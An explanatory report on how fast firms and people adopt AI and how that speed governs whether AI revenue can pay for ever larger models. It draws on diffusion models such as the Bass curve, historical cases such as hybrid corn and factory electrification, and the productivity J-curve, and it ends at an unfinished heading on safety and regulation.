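# Adoption speed and the reinvestment of AI revenue in larger models

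## What is the reinvestment loop, and where does adoption speed enter it?

Each new generation of large AI models costs the companies that build them several times more than the last. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the cost of training a leading model has been rising about 3.5-fold a year. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

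Investors can fund larger models for a while. Epoch AI cites December 2025 projections in which Anthropic expected to lose $5.2 billion that year on revenue of $4.5 billion, which would leave investors covering a little over half of its costs. But investors put money in because they expect customers to pay more than that later, and only customers provide recurring income. So how quickly people and firms adopt AI affects how soon its makers can afford the next, larger model.

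In the reinvestment loop, better AI brings in more revenue, revenue pays for more computing power ("compute"), and more compute makes better AI. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) call this the compute feedback loop in *An update on AI’s most important number*, published in Epoch AI's newsletter.

### One pass around the loop

A pass through the loop starts with money from customers, investors or lenders. Amazon and Alphabet own large stakes in Anthropic and also sell it computing power, so some of what they invest comes back to them as cloud sales, as Ehsan (2026) points out in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*.

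The company spends the money on chips and the data centres that house them, usually by reserving capacity that somebody else builds. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre, which draws as much power as roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build. If training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, they grow about twelvefold in that time. The company therefore orders capacity before it has the revenue to pay for it. The lead time is the gap between committing the money and earning it back.

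There is also a limit on how much compute the money can buy. Anthropic and OpenAI have so far expanded their compute faster than the world's total has grown, by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects that to end within a few years, once the leading companies hold so much of the total that their compute can grow only as fast as chip production does.

Once the chips arrive, companies use them for training, which builds a model, and inference, which runs the finished model for customers. A company pays to train a model once, and every copy benefits, but it pays for inference with every answer. Epoch AI treats output as proportional to inference compute, so doubling that compute runs twice as many copies and does twice as much work. Doubling total compute can double both training and inference compute. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from 80,000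 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and writes about AI risk, concludes that revenue should then "naively" almost double, even before counting the better model. Twice as many copies earn twice as much only if customers want the extra work.

The new model then goes on sale. Revenue is the number of adopters multiplied by the depth of use, meaning the average amount each one spends. A better model can raise either. It can also do jobs that the previous model could not, which raises the ceiling, the level at which revenue would flatten if the models stopped improving.

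Some of the revenue from customers pays for the inference they used, so not all of it is available for the next round. The share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers is the gross margin. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave an example with round, invented numbers in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published in 2026 as *We are near the end of the exponential*. A model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it earns $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, a gross margin of 75%, which leaves a profit of $2 billion after its training cost. In that same year, however, the company spends $10 billion training the successor, so it takes in $4 billion and spends $11 billion. The company loses money even though each model is profitable, and investors supply the missing $7 billion.

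The example gives a simple condition for a loop that pays for itself. Let *K* be the cost of training a model, *R* the revenue it earns while it is on sale, *m* the gross margin, and *g* the factor by which the next model costs more. The company needs no outside money when

*m* × *R* ≥ *g* × *K*.

With Amodei's numbers the left side is $3 billion, enough for a successor that costs three times as much. The successor costs ten times as much. (The condition leaves out salaries and the compute that goes into experiments, so the real hurdle is higher.)

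### Booked revenue and run-rate revenue

Companies report *R* in two ways. Booked revenue is what a company earned over a completed period under accounting rules. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13, multiplies monthly subscriptions by 12, and adds the two. By that method its run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to Ehsan, while the $16.96 billion it booked in the quarter to September comes to about $68 billion a year.

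Both figures are correct, but the run rate is higher when sales are growing quickly because the latest four weeks are larger than the average of the quarter before. It also reacts sooner to a good month. Anthropic's October figure was up about 14% on September's, just after a quarter in which growth had weakened and the company had gone back to an operating loss, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Run-rate revenue is more useful for judging where adoption is heading, but booked revenue is the better guide to what a company can pay, because bills for chips fall due in actual dollars.

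### Why each step costs a multiple of the last

The factor *g* is large because of the way models respond to compute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, stated the rule in *Three Observations* (2025): the intelligence of a model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it. If *C* is capability and *K* is spending on compute, then

*C* = *a* × log₁₀(*K*) + *b*,

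where *a* and *b* are constants. Going from $1 billion to $10 billion adds *a* to capability. Adding the same amount again takes $100 billion, and once more takes $1 trillion. This is why people in the industry count scale-ups in tenfolds. Intelligence has no natural unit, so the formula is safest as a description of test scores. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic sees scores rise in this way with the length of training across a wide variety of tasks.

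The same rule explains why a company does not put all its compute into training. In another of Amodei's hypothetical cases, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute, half of it on training. Raising training's share to 70% shifts $20 billion to training and makes the training run 1.4 times larger. The base-10 logarithm of 1.4 is about 0.15, so the company gets about 15% of the improvement that a tenfold scale-up would bring. Amodei thinks the money would often do more good serving customers.

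Two trends make the arithmetic more favorable than the formula suggests. First, chips are getting cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the compute used in leading training runs has grown fivefold a year while the cost has grown 3.5-fold, and an annual improvement of about 1.5-fold in chip performance per dollar accounts for nearly all of the difference. Second, training methods are improving. Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in the main phase of training was falling about threefold each year. A company with a flat budget would therefore still build better models every year, though its competitors would too, and with bigger budgets.

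If each equal step in capability costs several times more than the last, it must also be worth several times more to customers, or revenue won't keep up and the loop will stop paying for itself. Altman argues in his essay that the social and economic value of each equal step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially, so there is no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. He offers no measurements to support this, and he leads a company that depends on such investment.

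### What adoption speed changes

A product that is valuable to customers doesn't bring in revenue right away. Firms first have to hear about it, approve it, pay for it and work out what to do with it. The share of firms that have done so usually follows an S-shaped path over time, called the diffusion curve. The steepness of this curve affects the loop in two ways.

One is the amount of money that a pass returns. A model earns well only while it is among the best on offer, and the next one soon displaces it. *R* is whatever customers spend within that window. Suppose that customers in Amodei's example had moved at half the speed, so that the model earned $2 billion and cost $0.5 billion to run. After the training bill, $0.5 billion would remain where there had been $2 billion. Halving adoption cuts the model's profit by three quarters, because training costs the same however many people use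 the result. (Some of the lost sales are only late, since a firm that finishes its approvals after a year will buy the successor.)

Adoption speed also affects how long each pass through the loop takes. Amodei expects very powerful AI within a few years but is much less sure when the trillions in revenue would follow, perhaps one or two years later and at most five. With two years of construction added, a full pass takes three to seven years. Companies shorten the wait by ordering early with investors' money, so investors' beliefs about adoption matter before customers have paid anything.

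Slow adoption does not hold back the model already in training. Amodei explained to Patel that a company chooses its total compute in advance and that demand then determines how it is split between serving customers and research. If customers use less than expected, more chips are free for research, and the company trains a stronger model at a loss. It can then no longer afford its next order of chips.

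None of this applies to a different loop, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI. 80,000 Hours distinguishes this "algorithmic" loop from the one that runs through revenue and chips, and judges that the evidence for the revenue-and-chips loop is stronger. The algorithmic loop needs no customers, because the AI's work goes straight into its successor, although somebody still has to pay for the compute. People in the industry tend to call this "closing the loop", a phrase that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, uses for the core of Anthropic's business plan in its stock-market filing.

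### Will revenue catch up before the capital runs out?

Jeffrey Heninger's *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (2025), written for a training programme for AI safety researchers, estimates how fast AI companies' capital and revenue were growing. The total capital received grew 2.2-fold a year at OpenAI, 3.5-fold at Anthropic and 3.3-fold at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Revenue growth was harder to measure. Heninger used booked annual figures, because companies choose which months to announce a run rate for, and estimated growth of perhaps threefold a year, with a very wide range for Anthropic.

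Heninger then extended the capital trends, "recklessly" by the post's own description. By July 2027 the three companies would have raised about $780 billion, over 60% of the venture capital under management in the United States. By July 2033 the total would exceed the world's current wealth. Only new wealth, much of it generated by AI, could keep such a trend going. If its trend held, OpenAI's revenue would reach $1.4 trillion in 2029, enough to cover its capital needs that year, but OpenAI was forecasting $100 billion to $125 billion. Heninger concluded that either the companies would beat their own forecasts or the growth in capital would not last much longer.

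A commenter under the post objected that the comparison had little use, because spending depends on how much companies can raise, which depends on expected growth, so spending will adjust when growth slows. The commenter argued that the revenue ceiling is what matters, and roughly estimated that a single company could earn $100 billion a year from assistants that cannot work on their own, based on five million highly paid professionals at $20,000 a year each. More capable models would raise that ceiling.

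Capital has not run out so far. Using Anthropic as a case study, Hutcheson (2026) finds in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic had received about $30 billion when Heninger wrote. By October 2026 it had raised $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz, slightly ahead of Heninger's trend. It still held $131 billion of that. Heninger had assumed that companies spend most of their capital soon after receiving it. This was wrong for Anthropic, which since its founding had spent only about $10 billion more than it took in from customers. Its larger expenses are still to come, since Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy compute.

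Some people who follow these numbers expect the loop to speed up. Each pass would produce models that can do more kinds of work, the new work would bring in more money than the last scale-up cost, and AI revenue would keep departing from the growth pattern of earlier industries. Others expect ordinary adoption to limit the loop. In their view, growth has been fast because the technology is new, and as more of the customers who want AI get it, annual growth will fall from threefold to twofold, then to 50%, and then to the 20% or 30% of a mature technology company. Amodei's view is somewhere between the two. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast".

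According to You and Bye, the disagreement is about whether revenue grows through progress or through diffusion. Growth can last as long as the models keep improving if each new level of capability starts its own diffusion curve, but a single curve for AI as a whole would flatten even while the models improve. In a calculation that You and Bye call very naive, the leading companies' revenue would equal the present world economy in about six years if it tripled every year.

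## How fast did earlier technologies spread, and how is that estimated?

The history of earlier products gives some idea of when growth along a diffusion curve normally begins to slow, which helps in judging whether AI revenue is following a single curve. Since the 1950s economists and marketing researchers have fitted S-shaped curves to the spread of seed, machinery, household appliances and telephones. The curves are flat at first because few people know or trust a new product, steep in the middle, and flat again at the end because few people are left to adopt it.

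### Hybrid corn and the logistic curve

In the 1930s American farmers began to replace ordinary corn seed with hybrid seed, which yielded roughly 15% to 20% more. Some places switched years earlier than others, and some switched much faster once they had started. To compare them, the economist Zvi Griliches fitted the same kind of curve, the logistic, to every state and crop-reporting district. In Griliches (1957), *Hybrid Corn*, the share of corn acreage under hybrid seed follows

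share = *M* / (1 + e^(−(*a* + *bt*))),

where *t* is time in years, *M* is the ceiling, *b* is the slope, or speed of the change, and *a* sets the date at which the curve starts to rise. If *F* is the fraction of the ceiling reached so far, the same curve grows at the rate

d*F*/d*t* = *bF*(1 − *F*).

Growth therefore needs both people who already use the product (*F*) and people who don't yet (1 − *F*). It is fastest when half of the eventual users have adopted.

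Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, translated the slopes into years for general scientific readers. With a slope of 1.0, hybrids went from 12% to 88% of acreage in four years; with a slope of 0.5, they took eight. Parts of Iowa had reached 10% by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia got there only after 1948. Most of the Corn Belt ended up close to 100%, but the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas levelled off at 30% to 60%, because hybrids weren't profitable on poor land. Griliches found that profit explained much of this variation. Seed companies went first to the places with the largest markets, and farmers switched faster where the extra bushels were worth more.

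Almost no farmer planted all his land with hybrids the first time. The share of farmers who had tried the seed was therefore higher than the share of acreage planted with it, and the seed companies' sales depended on acreage.

### The Bass model

A logistic curve cannot start from zero. If *F* is 0, growth is 0 and nobody ever adopts. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, got round this by letting some people adopt on their own and others because earlier buyers had. The Bass model is

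d*F*/d*t* = (1 − *F*)(*p* + *qF*).

Here 1 − *F* is the fraction of eventual adopters who have not yet adopted, and *p* + *qF* is the rate at which they adopt. The coefficient of innovation, *p*, is the part of that rate that does not depend on how many others have adopted. The coefficient of imitation, *q*, is multiplied by *F*, so its effect grows as more people adopt. With *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38, the remaining people adopt at a rate of 3% a year at launch and 22% a year once half of the eventual adopters have bought.

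To find *F* at any date, put everything that contains *F* on one side and integrate from *F* = 0 at launch. This gives

ln[(*p* + *qF*) / (*p*(1 − *F*))] = (*p* + *q*)*t*,

and solving for *F* gives

*F*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*)) / (1 + (*q*/*p*)e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*)).

Multiplying *F* by the ceiling *M* turns the fraction into a number of adopters. First-time sales peak where d*F*/d*t* is largest. Multiplied out, d*F*/d*t* is *p* + (*q* − *p*)*F* − *qF*², a downward-opening parabola in *F*, and its top is at *F* = (*q* − *p*)/2*q*. At that value the left side of the logarithmic equation reduces to ln(*q*/*p*), so the peak comes at

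*t** = ln(*q*/*p*) / (*p* + *q*).

If *q* is smaller than *p*, sales fall from the first day. If *p* is zero, the equation becomes the logistic, with *q* as its slope.

Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables. It matched the size and timing of their sales peaks well, and Bass used it for a long-range forecast of colour television sales.

The Gompertz curve, *F* = e^(−*k*e^(−*ct*)) with constants *k* and *c*, is a common alternative to the logistic. It rises steeply early on and then has a long, slow tail, and it is steepest at 37% of the ceiling, compared with 50% for the logistic. Metcalfe notes in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* that many real diffusion curves are lopsided in this way.

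Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. If first-time sales of a product peak when 40 million people have bought it, the logistic curve implies a ceiling of 80 million buyers and the Gompertz curve a ceiling of about 109 million.

### What average values imply

*A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) pooled 213 applications from 15 articles. The average coefficients were about *p* = 0.03 for innovation and *q* = 0.38 for imitation.

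| Years since launch | Share of eventual adopters | Added during the year (percentage points) | Total compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 3.6 | – |
| 2 | 8.5% | 4.9 | 2.4 times |
| 3 | 15% | 6.5 | 1.8 times |
| 4 | 23% | 8.3 | 1.5 times |
| 5 | 33% | 9.8 | 1.4 times |
| 6 | 44% | 10.8 | 1.3 times |
| 7 | 55% | 11.0 | 1.2 times |

In the model, sales peak after about 6.2 years, when 46% of the eventual adopters have bought. The annual growth multiple starts falling much sooner, from 2.4 to 1.5 between the second and fourth years, while the number of new adopters is still rising and more than three quarters of the market has yet to buy. A falling growth rate by itself is therefore poor evidence that a product is near its ceiling, since the model predicts the same decline for an ordinary successful product.

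The equation also gives a rough limit on how fast imitation can drive growth. When most new users adopt by imitation but the ceiling is still far away, the number of users multiplies by about e^(*q*−*p*) a year, or 1.4 at the average values. For users to triple every year through imitation, *q* would have to be about 1.1, nearly three times the average.

Estimates of *p* and *q* vary widely. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of course notes on the marketing literature, gives means from 0.0007 to 0.03 for *p* and from 0.38 to 0.53 for *q*. For developed countries it lists 0.001 and 0.51. With those values, sales peak a little over twelve years after launch, about twice as long as in the table. Most of the difference comes from *p*, which governs the early years, when sales are low.

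### Firms take longer than the count of adopters suggests

Much of AI companies' revenue comes from businesses, so evidence on how firms adopted earlier technologies may be a closer match than evidence on televisions. Mansfield's *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961) followed twelve innovations in the coal, steel, brewing and railway industries. Metcalfe reports that it took five to ten years on average, and in many cases longer, for half of the firms in an industry to begin using an important innovation. Mansfield later wrote in a survey of the field, *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, that it generally took more than ten years for all the major firms to start, and some firms waited decades.

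Mansfield fitted a logistic curve to each innovation and then tried to explain the slopes. Slides by the economist Nancy Stokey, Stokey (2018), reproduce the resulting equation:

slope = industry constant + 0.530 × profitability − 0.27 × size of investment,

where the size of the investment is the average initial outlay relative to the average assets of firms in the industry. Firms moved faster when an innovation paid well and cost little to install. The correlation between the actual and predicted slopes is 0.997, which sounds better than it is. The equation has four industry constants and two coefficients, so Mansfield was fitting six numbers to twelve observations. The direction of the two effects is more believable than the precision, and it agrees with what Griliches found for corn.

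These figures count a firm as an adopter from the first time it uses an innovation. Full conversion took much longer. Mansfield studied 30 railways replacing steam locomotives with diesels, and according to Metcalfe, over 70% of them needed more than eight years to finish and 10% needed more than 14. An industry's use of an innovation is the share of firms that have adopted it multiplied by the share of operations the average adopter has converted. If half the firms have adopted and each has converted 40% of its operations, only 20% of the industry's work has changed, and suppliers earn money only on that 20%.

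### How long did technologies take to reach other countries?

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates the adoption lag, which is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a country. The estimated average was 45 years across 15 technologies and 166 countries over two centuries.

Most countries have no record of when their first telephone or truck arrived, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the shape of later growth. In their model, the output that a country gets from a new technology rises quickly at first and then more slowly, because each additional version of the technology adds less. A country where this growth is still slowing sharply must therefore have adopted the technology recently. The 2008 draft of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008), put the average adoption lag at 47 years. The method produced precise and plausible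 lags for about two thirds of the 1,278 pairs of country and technology. The standard deviation was 39 years, nearly as large as the average, so the average is a weak guide to any particular technology. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for 18%.

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separated the date a technology arrived in a country from how deeply it was then used. On a graph of telephone lines relative to national income, for example, late arrival shifts a country's curve to the right and shallow use shifts it down. Across 25 technologies and 139 countries, the average lag in arrival was 42 years, and non-Western countries' use of the technologies they had adopted was 47% of the Western level.

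Adoption lags in poor countries have shrunk over time towards those in rich countries, but the gap in depth of use is wider for recent technologies than for those invented 200 years ago. So a company that sells in every country soon after launch can still earn most of its money in a few of them.

The logistic and Bass curves describe only the spread of users. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that technologies do not follow a logistic path once the data include how intensively people use them. This is unsurprising, since the number of computers per firm can keep growing after every firm has one.

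### Has diffusion become faster?

Household goods spread faster in the United States over the twentieth century. Van den Bulte (2000), in *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, studied 31 electrical durables between 1923 and 1996. A product that reached 5% of households in 1946 took an estimated 13.8 years to go from 10% to 90% of its adoption ceiling, while one that reached 5% in 1980 took 6.9 years. The speed of adoption grew by about 2% a year.

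Van den Bulte found that rising purchasing power, the business cycle, demographic change and a different mix of products explained almost all of the acceleration, with no separate trend left over. This affects whether the trend can be extended to AI. If people had simply become quicker to take up new things, the next product should spread faster than the last, whatever it is. If richer buyers and easier products were responsible, speed depends on who is buying and what they have to change to use the product (the causes of slow diffusion are covered later in the report).

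Comparing countries, Comin and Hobijn also found that newer technologies arrived sooner throughout the two centuries they studied, so the acceleration began long before digital technology. In an earlier study, they found markedly faster diffusion after the Second World War, which they attributed to countries becoming more alike in education, type of government, openness to trade and use of the preceding technologies.

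The newest estimates come from the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years, though the averages for individual technologies vary widely.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
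| Spindles | 1779 | 117 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The figures at the bottom of the table are somewhat doubtful, so the fall from 117 years to two may be overstated. For 4G, Fink and colleagues count everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they subscribe. The 4G data also end in 2023, 14 years after the launch, so a country that takes 30 years to adopt cannot appear yet, which lowers the averages for new technologies.

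Electric cars show that the starting date can matter even more. Fink and colleagues date the invention to a General Motors prototype of 1973, and their figures for cars on the road begin in 2010, 37 years later. Counting from the first mass-market model instead would give a lag of a few years.

Diffusion seems to have sped up, and a reasonable measure of how much is that the time household goods took to spread halved between 1946 and 1980. The lags of a few years for the latest digital networks are much weaker evidence, and they measure when a network arrives in a country, which may be long before people use it heavily.

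### How reliable are forecasts from these curves?

Fitting a curve to a technology's adoption is easy once the technology has finished spreading. AcaWiki's *Hybrid corn*, a summary of the 1957 paper, reports that a logistic curve explained at least 98% of the variation in the paper's data. Forecasting from the first few years is much harder, mainly because early data contain very little information about the ceiling on adoption.

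Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, a survey of Bass-type models, give the form in which Bass first estimated the equation. If *S* is the number of adopters so far, the number who will adopt in the next period is

*pM* + (*q* − *p*)*S* − (*q*/*M*)*S*².

For example, one invented product has a ceiling of 100 million people, with *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38, and another has a ceiling of 200 million, with *p* = 0.015 and *q* = 0.365. The first two terms are identical for both products, and the last term is small while *S* is small. After three years the products have 15.1 million and 15.5 million users, a difference that an ordinary survey would miss. After ten years they have 81 million and 127 million.

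Forecasters can try to avoid this problem by borrowing *p* and *q* from similar past products. Sultan and colleagues proposed combining the averages from their meta-analysis with whatever new data exist. But the result then depends heavily on which past products count as similar. Suppose a new product has 15 million users after three years. If *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38, those users are 15% of the ceiling, so the ceiling is about 100 million. With the course notes' averages for developed countries, the same users are 0.7% of the ceiling, so the ceiling is about 2.1 billion.

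Some writers are more optimistic. *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model*, a textbook chapter, holds that the first few periods of sales can produce a fairly good forecast. Its examples are video recorders and answering machines, whose full sales curves were already known when they were chosen. *Product Adoption and Diffusion* warns that estimates become stable only once the data include the sales peak, when the forecast is much less useful. Better statistical methods help somewhat. Langrené and colleagues describe a comparison in which one computer search method gave unbiased estimates from data that stopped before the peak, where others might fail. But no method can identify a future bend in the sales curve if the market turns out larger or smaller than anyone assumed.

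The samples also leave out most failures. The abstract of *Diffusion of New Products* presents the Bass curve as a regularity that has held across many products and countries, but those products sold well enough for somebody to collect the figures. Langrené and colleagues cite the Dvorak keyboard of 1932, a more convenient layout than QWERTY that never caught on. In the Bass equation, *F* eventually climbs to 100% whenever *p* is above zero, so a failed product can appear only as one with a tiny ceiling or a tiny *p*. Among older technologies, Fink and colleagues likewise include only those that both rich and poor countries adopted widely. The averages therefore describe how fast a technology spreads if it succeeds.

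Studies also measure from different starting points. Van den Bulte's starts when a product reaches 5% of households, which leaves out the years before that. Radio, television and mobile phones, which needed large investments in infrastructure, spread faster than other products after that point, possibly because much of the infrastructure had been built by then. Applying the 6.9 years to a product that has just gone on sale will overestimate how quickly it spreads.

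And *q* may not measure imitation. If people with higher incomes buy first and everyone else follows as prices fall, sales trace an S-curve even if nobody copies anyone else. *Market Entry and Diffusion*, another set of course notes, summarises work by Van den Bulte and Joshi, who divided buyers into influential people and imitators. Their model fitted better than the standard one, and they showed that fitting the Bass equation to such a market shifts the estimated parameters. Whether imitation or falling prices drive sales matters most to a forecast when conditions change, because word of mouth would continue after a price rise, whereas sales that depended on falling prices would stop.

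Adoption ceilings also change over time. Griliches warned in 1960 that the ceiling for hybrid corn would change with better hybrids and better markets for corn. Metcalfe adds that an invention rarely stays the same as it spreads, because producers keep improving it as they learn from users, and that the speed of diffusion depends on the capacity to supply a product as well as the demand for it. When the ceiling itself rises along an S-curve, adoption can look like one logistic curve stacked on another.

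In 1987 Norton and Bass developed a version of the diffusion model for successive generations of a product, which Langrené and colleagues reproduce. Each generation has its own start date, adds to the ceiling, and takes over users of the one before. These transfers cancel out in the total, so total sales are the sum of the separate curves. The model puts You and Bye's question about progress and diffusion into a form that can be calculated. If a second generation of the product in the first table arrives at the end of year three and doubles the total ceiling, growth in year four is 1.8-fold instead of 1.5-fold. Growth returns to 1.5-fold in year five, and keeping it higher would take another generation with a larger market than the last.

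## What slowed earlier technologies, and do the same obstacles hold for AI?

A diffusion curve shows how quickly a technology spread, but not what slowed it. For AI, the causes of delay matter as much as the speed, because better models could remove some obstacles but not others. Writers on computers, and now on AI, have relied heavily on one historical case, the electrification of American factories.

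### Electric motors in steam-age factories

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and factories were probably driving machinery with it a year later. But in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, and 3% of homes had electric light, according to the Faster, Please! newsletter essay *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. The gains from electricity did not appear in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station. The Stanford economist Paul David drew attention to this slow start in a 1990 article, hoping it would help economists make sense of computers.

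Factory layout contributed a lot to the delay. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how one steam engine usually turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day even when few machines were working, and if a shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped.

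The first owners to buy motors changed almost none of this. They replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts. In the 1890s a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, ran 1,200 looms from a single motor. The gain was modest, and in 1891 steam was still cheaper for plants that used a lot of power. Over the following decades manufacturers moved to a motor for each group of machines, and then to a motor for each machine. The machines no longer had to line up with a shaft, so manufacturers could arrange them in the order the work passed through the factory.

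Steam engines made up around 80% of the capacity for driving machines at the turn of the century, and electric motors made up about 78% in 1929. Output per hour of labour grew about 1.3% a year over the three decades to 1919 and, by the index Devine uses, 5.6% a year in the 1920s. The evidence linking this jump to electricity is its timing and what engineers of the period reported, so we can't tell from these figures how much of it came from motors. But buying motors was clearly not enough. Manufacturers had to work out new layouts by experiment and change how they hired, trained and organised people. Some older plants were still using motors to turn their shafts in the 1960s.

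### Redesigning work around AI

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor used David's case in a general argument about AI. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes four stages, which are inventing a method such as the large language model, building products that use it, customers deciding to adopt those products, and diffusion, the wider process in which firms, habits and sometimes laws change as use spreads. Each stage takes its own time, so a sudden jump in what models can do need not bring a sudden change in the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large effects to take decades. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor.

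Software engineering is the trade that AI has changed fastest, and it already has something like the old ceiling shafts. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, divides the job into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that the engineer understands well enough to answer for. Coding was perhaps a third of the work, and it is the only part that AI has compressed. A formula called Amdahl's law gives the limit on the gain. If AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by

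1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

If coding takes a third of an engineer's time (*f* = 1/3) and becomes ten times as fast, the engineer works 1.43 times as fast overall. Even instant coding would make the engineer only 1.5 times as fast. Amodei invoked the same law when he told Patel that coding models sped up work by maybe 15% to 20% overall, compared with 5% six months earlier. A firm that wants a speedup above 1.5 times has to reorganise the other two thirds of the job.

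Reorganising around software ought to be easier than reorganising around motors, because a firm can try a new procedure with one team and drop it a month later without altering its building. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, and that firms hesitate to share sensitive data with AI companies. Each firm therefore has to learn a lot for itself, and what one insurer learns about handling claims may not help another.

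### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also costs money. A firm that adopts a technology with many uses has to train people, rewrite procedures and clean up its data. This work creates lasting value, but accounts mostly record it as an ordinary running cost. Measured productivity therefore falls at first, or grows more slowly, and later climbs past its old level. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve, because its plot over time looks like the letter J.

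Suppose a firm of 100 people produces 100 units a year. It buys AI tools and assigns ten people for a year to rewriting procedures and teaching their colleagues. Output drops to 90, and measured productivity falls by 10%, although the other 90 people are working as well as before. The next year the ten return to their jobs, and the new procedures let the firm produce 120 units. Measured productivity rises by a third, which exaggerates the improvement because the year of rewriting is not counted as an input to the higher output.

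The electrification of American manufacturing supports the idea of a long wait followed by a surge better than it supports an actual dip. On Devine's index, output per unit of capital did fall from 100 in 1879 to 49 in 1919, then recovered to 75 by 1929 and was above 100 again by 1948. But electricity can't have caused the first part of the fall. The index was already down to 78 in 1889, when motors provided about 15,000 of the 5.8 million horsepower that drove factory machines, or roughly 0.3%. Output per hour of labour grew more slowly for a time but never fell.

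David later argued that computers followed the same pattern as electricity, and defended the comparison against skeptics who thought the two technologies had little in common. He held that such new technologies need supporting inventions before their benefits appear in measured productivity.

Patel raised a 2025 experiment in which experienced programmers used AI tools on code they already knew. They felt more productive but were about 20% less productive. A J-curve would predict a loss like this while people learn the tools, but a simpler explanation is that the tools weren't good enough yet. An experiment that measures output once can't distinguish between the two. Amodei answered that the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable, since a company under such commercial pressure had no time for tools that only felt useful. But he has a stake in the claim and was describing unusually skilled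 users, so his account is little evidence of what an ordinary firm would see in its first year.

During the dip, a customer pays for AI and for the reorganisation at the same time and gets little return from either, so some managers will cancel the AI. Suppliers have begun to do part of the reorganisation work. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, reported in September 2025 that OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models into their operations. This can shorten the dip, but sending engineers costs more than selling software over the internet, so the supplier keeps less of what the customer pays.

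### Infrastructure and prices

Electric power also spread slowly because power stations and wires had to be built first. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, the economist Tyler Cowen says the United States took 40 years to distribute electricity well, which he considers quick by most standards. In the early 1890s, young electric utilities often could not supply a large factory with enough direct current, or could do so only at a high price. Small workshops had more reason to switch early because they gained the most from replacing their small, inefficient steam engines.

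Price held back home computers as well. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that people who wanted the internet in the 1990s first had to buy an expensive computer. Many waited years for prices to come down, and in the meantime got some practice at work or at a friend's house.

Most of these obstacles don't apply to AI's customers. AI reaches people through devices and networks they already have, many can try it for free, and a company can offer a new model to all its users on the day of release. Mansfield's finding that firms adopt an innovation faster when it needs little investment also favours AI, because AI companies and their suppliers pay to build the data centres and customers rent the use of them.

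Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant release removes one barrier, and think it has probably made diffusion "slightly faster", but they object to treating release as use. Almost a year after OpenAI put "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using one on any given day. Use jumped when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a feature that picks the model automatically. The jump is less favourable to their case, because it shows that the obstacle was a menu few people opened, which OpenAI could remove with one change to the product, although institutions don't usually change that way.

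Firms also have a newer reason to wait. Cowen expects people will have to rebuild some of what they make with AI when new systems come out a few months later. A manager who believes this might buy subscriptions now and put off the costly reorganisation until the tools change less often. Rapid progress could then speed up initial adoption but delay the deeper use that brings in more revenue.

### Safety, regulation and liability

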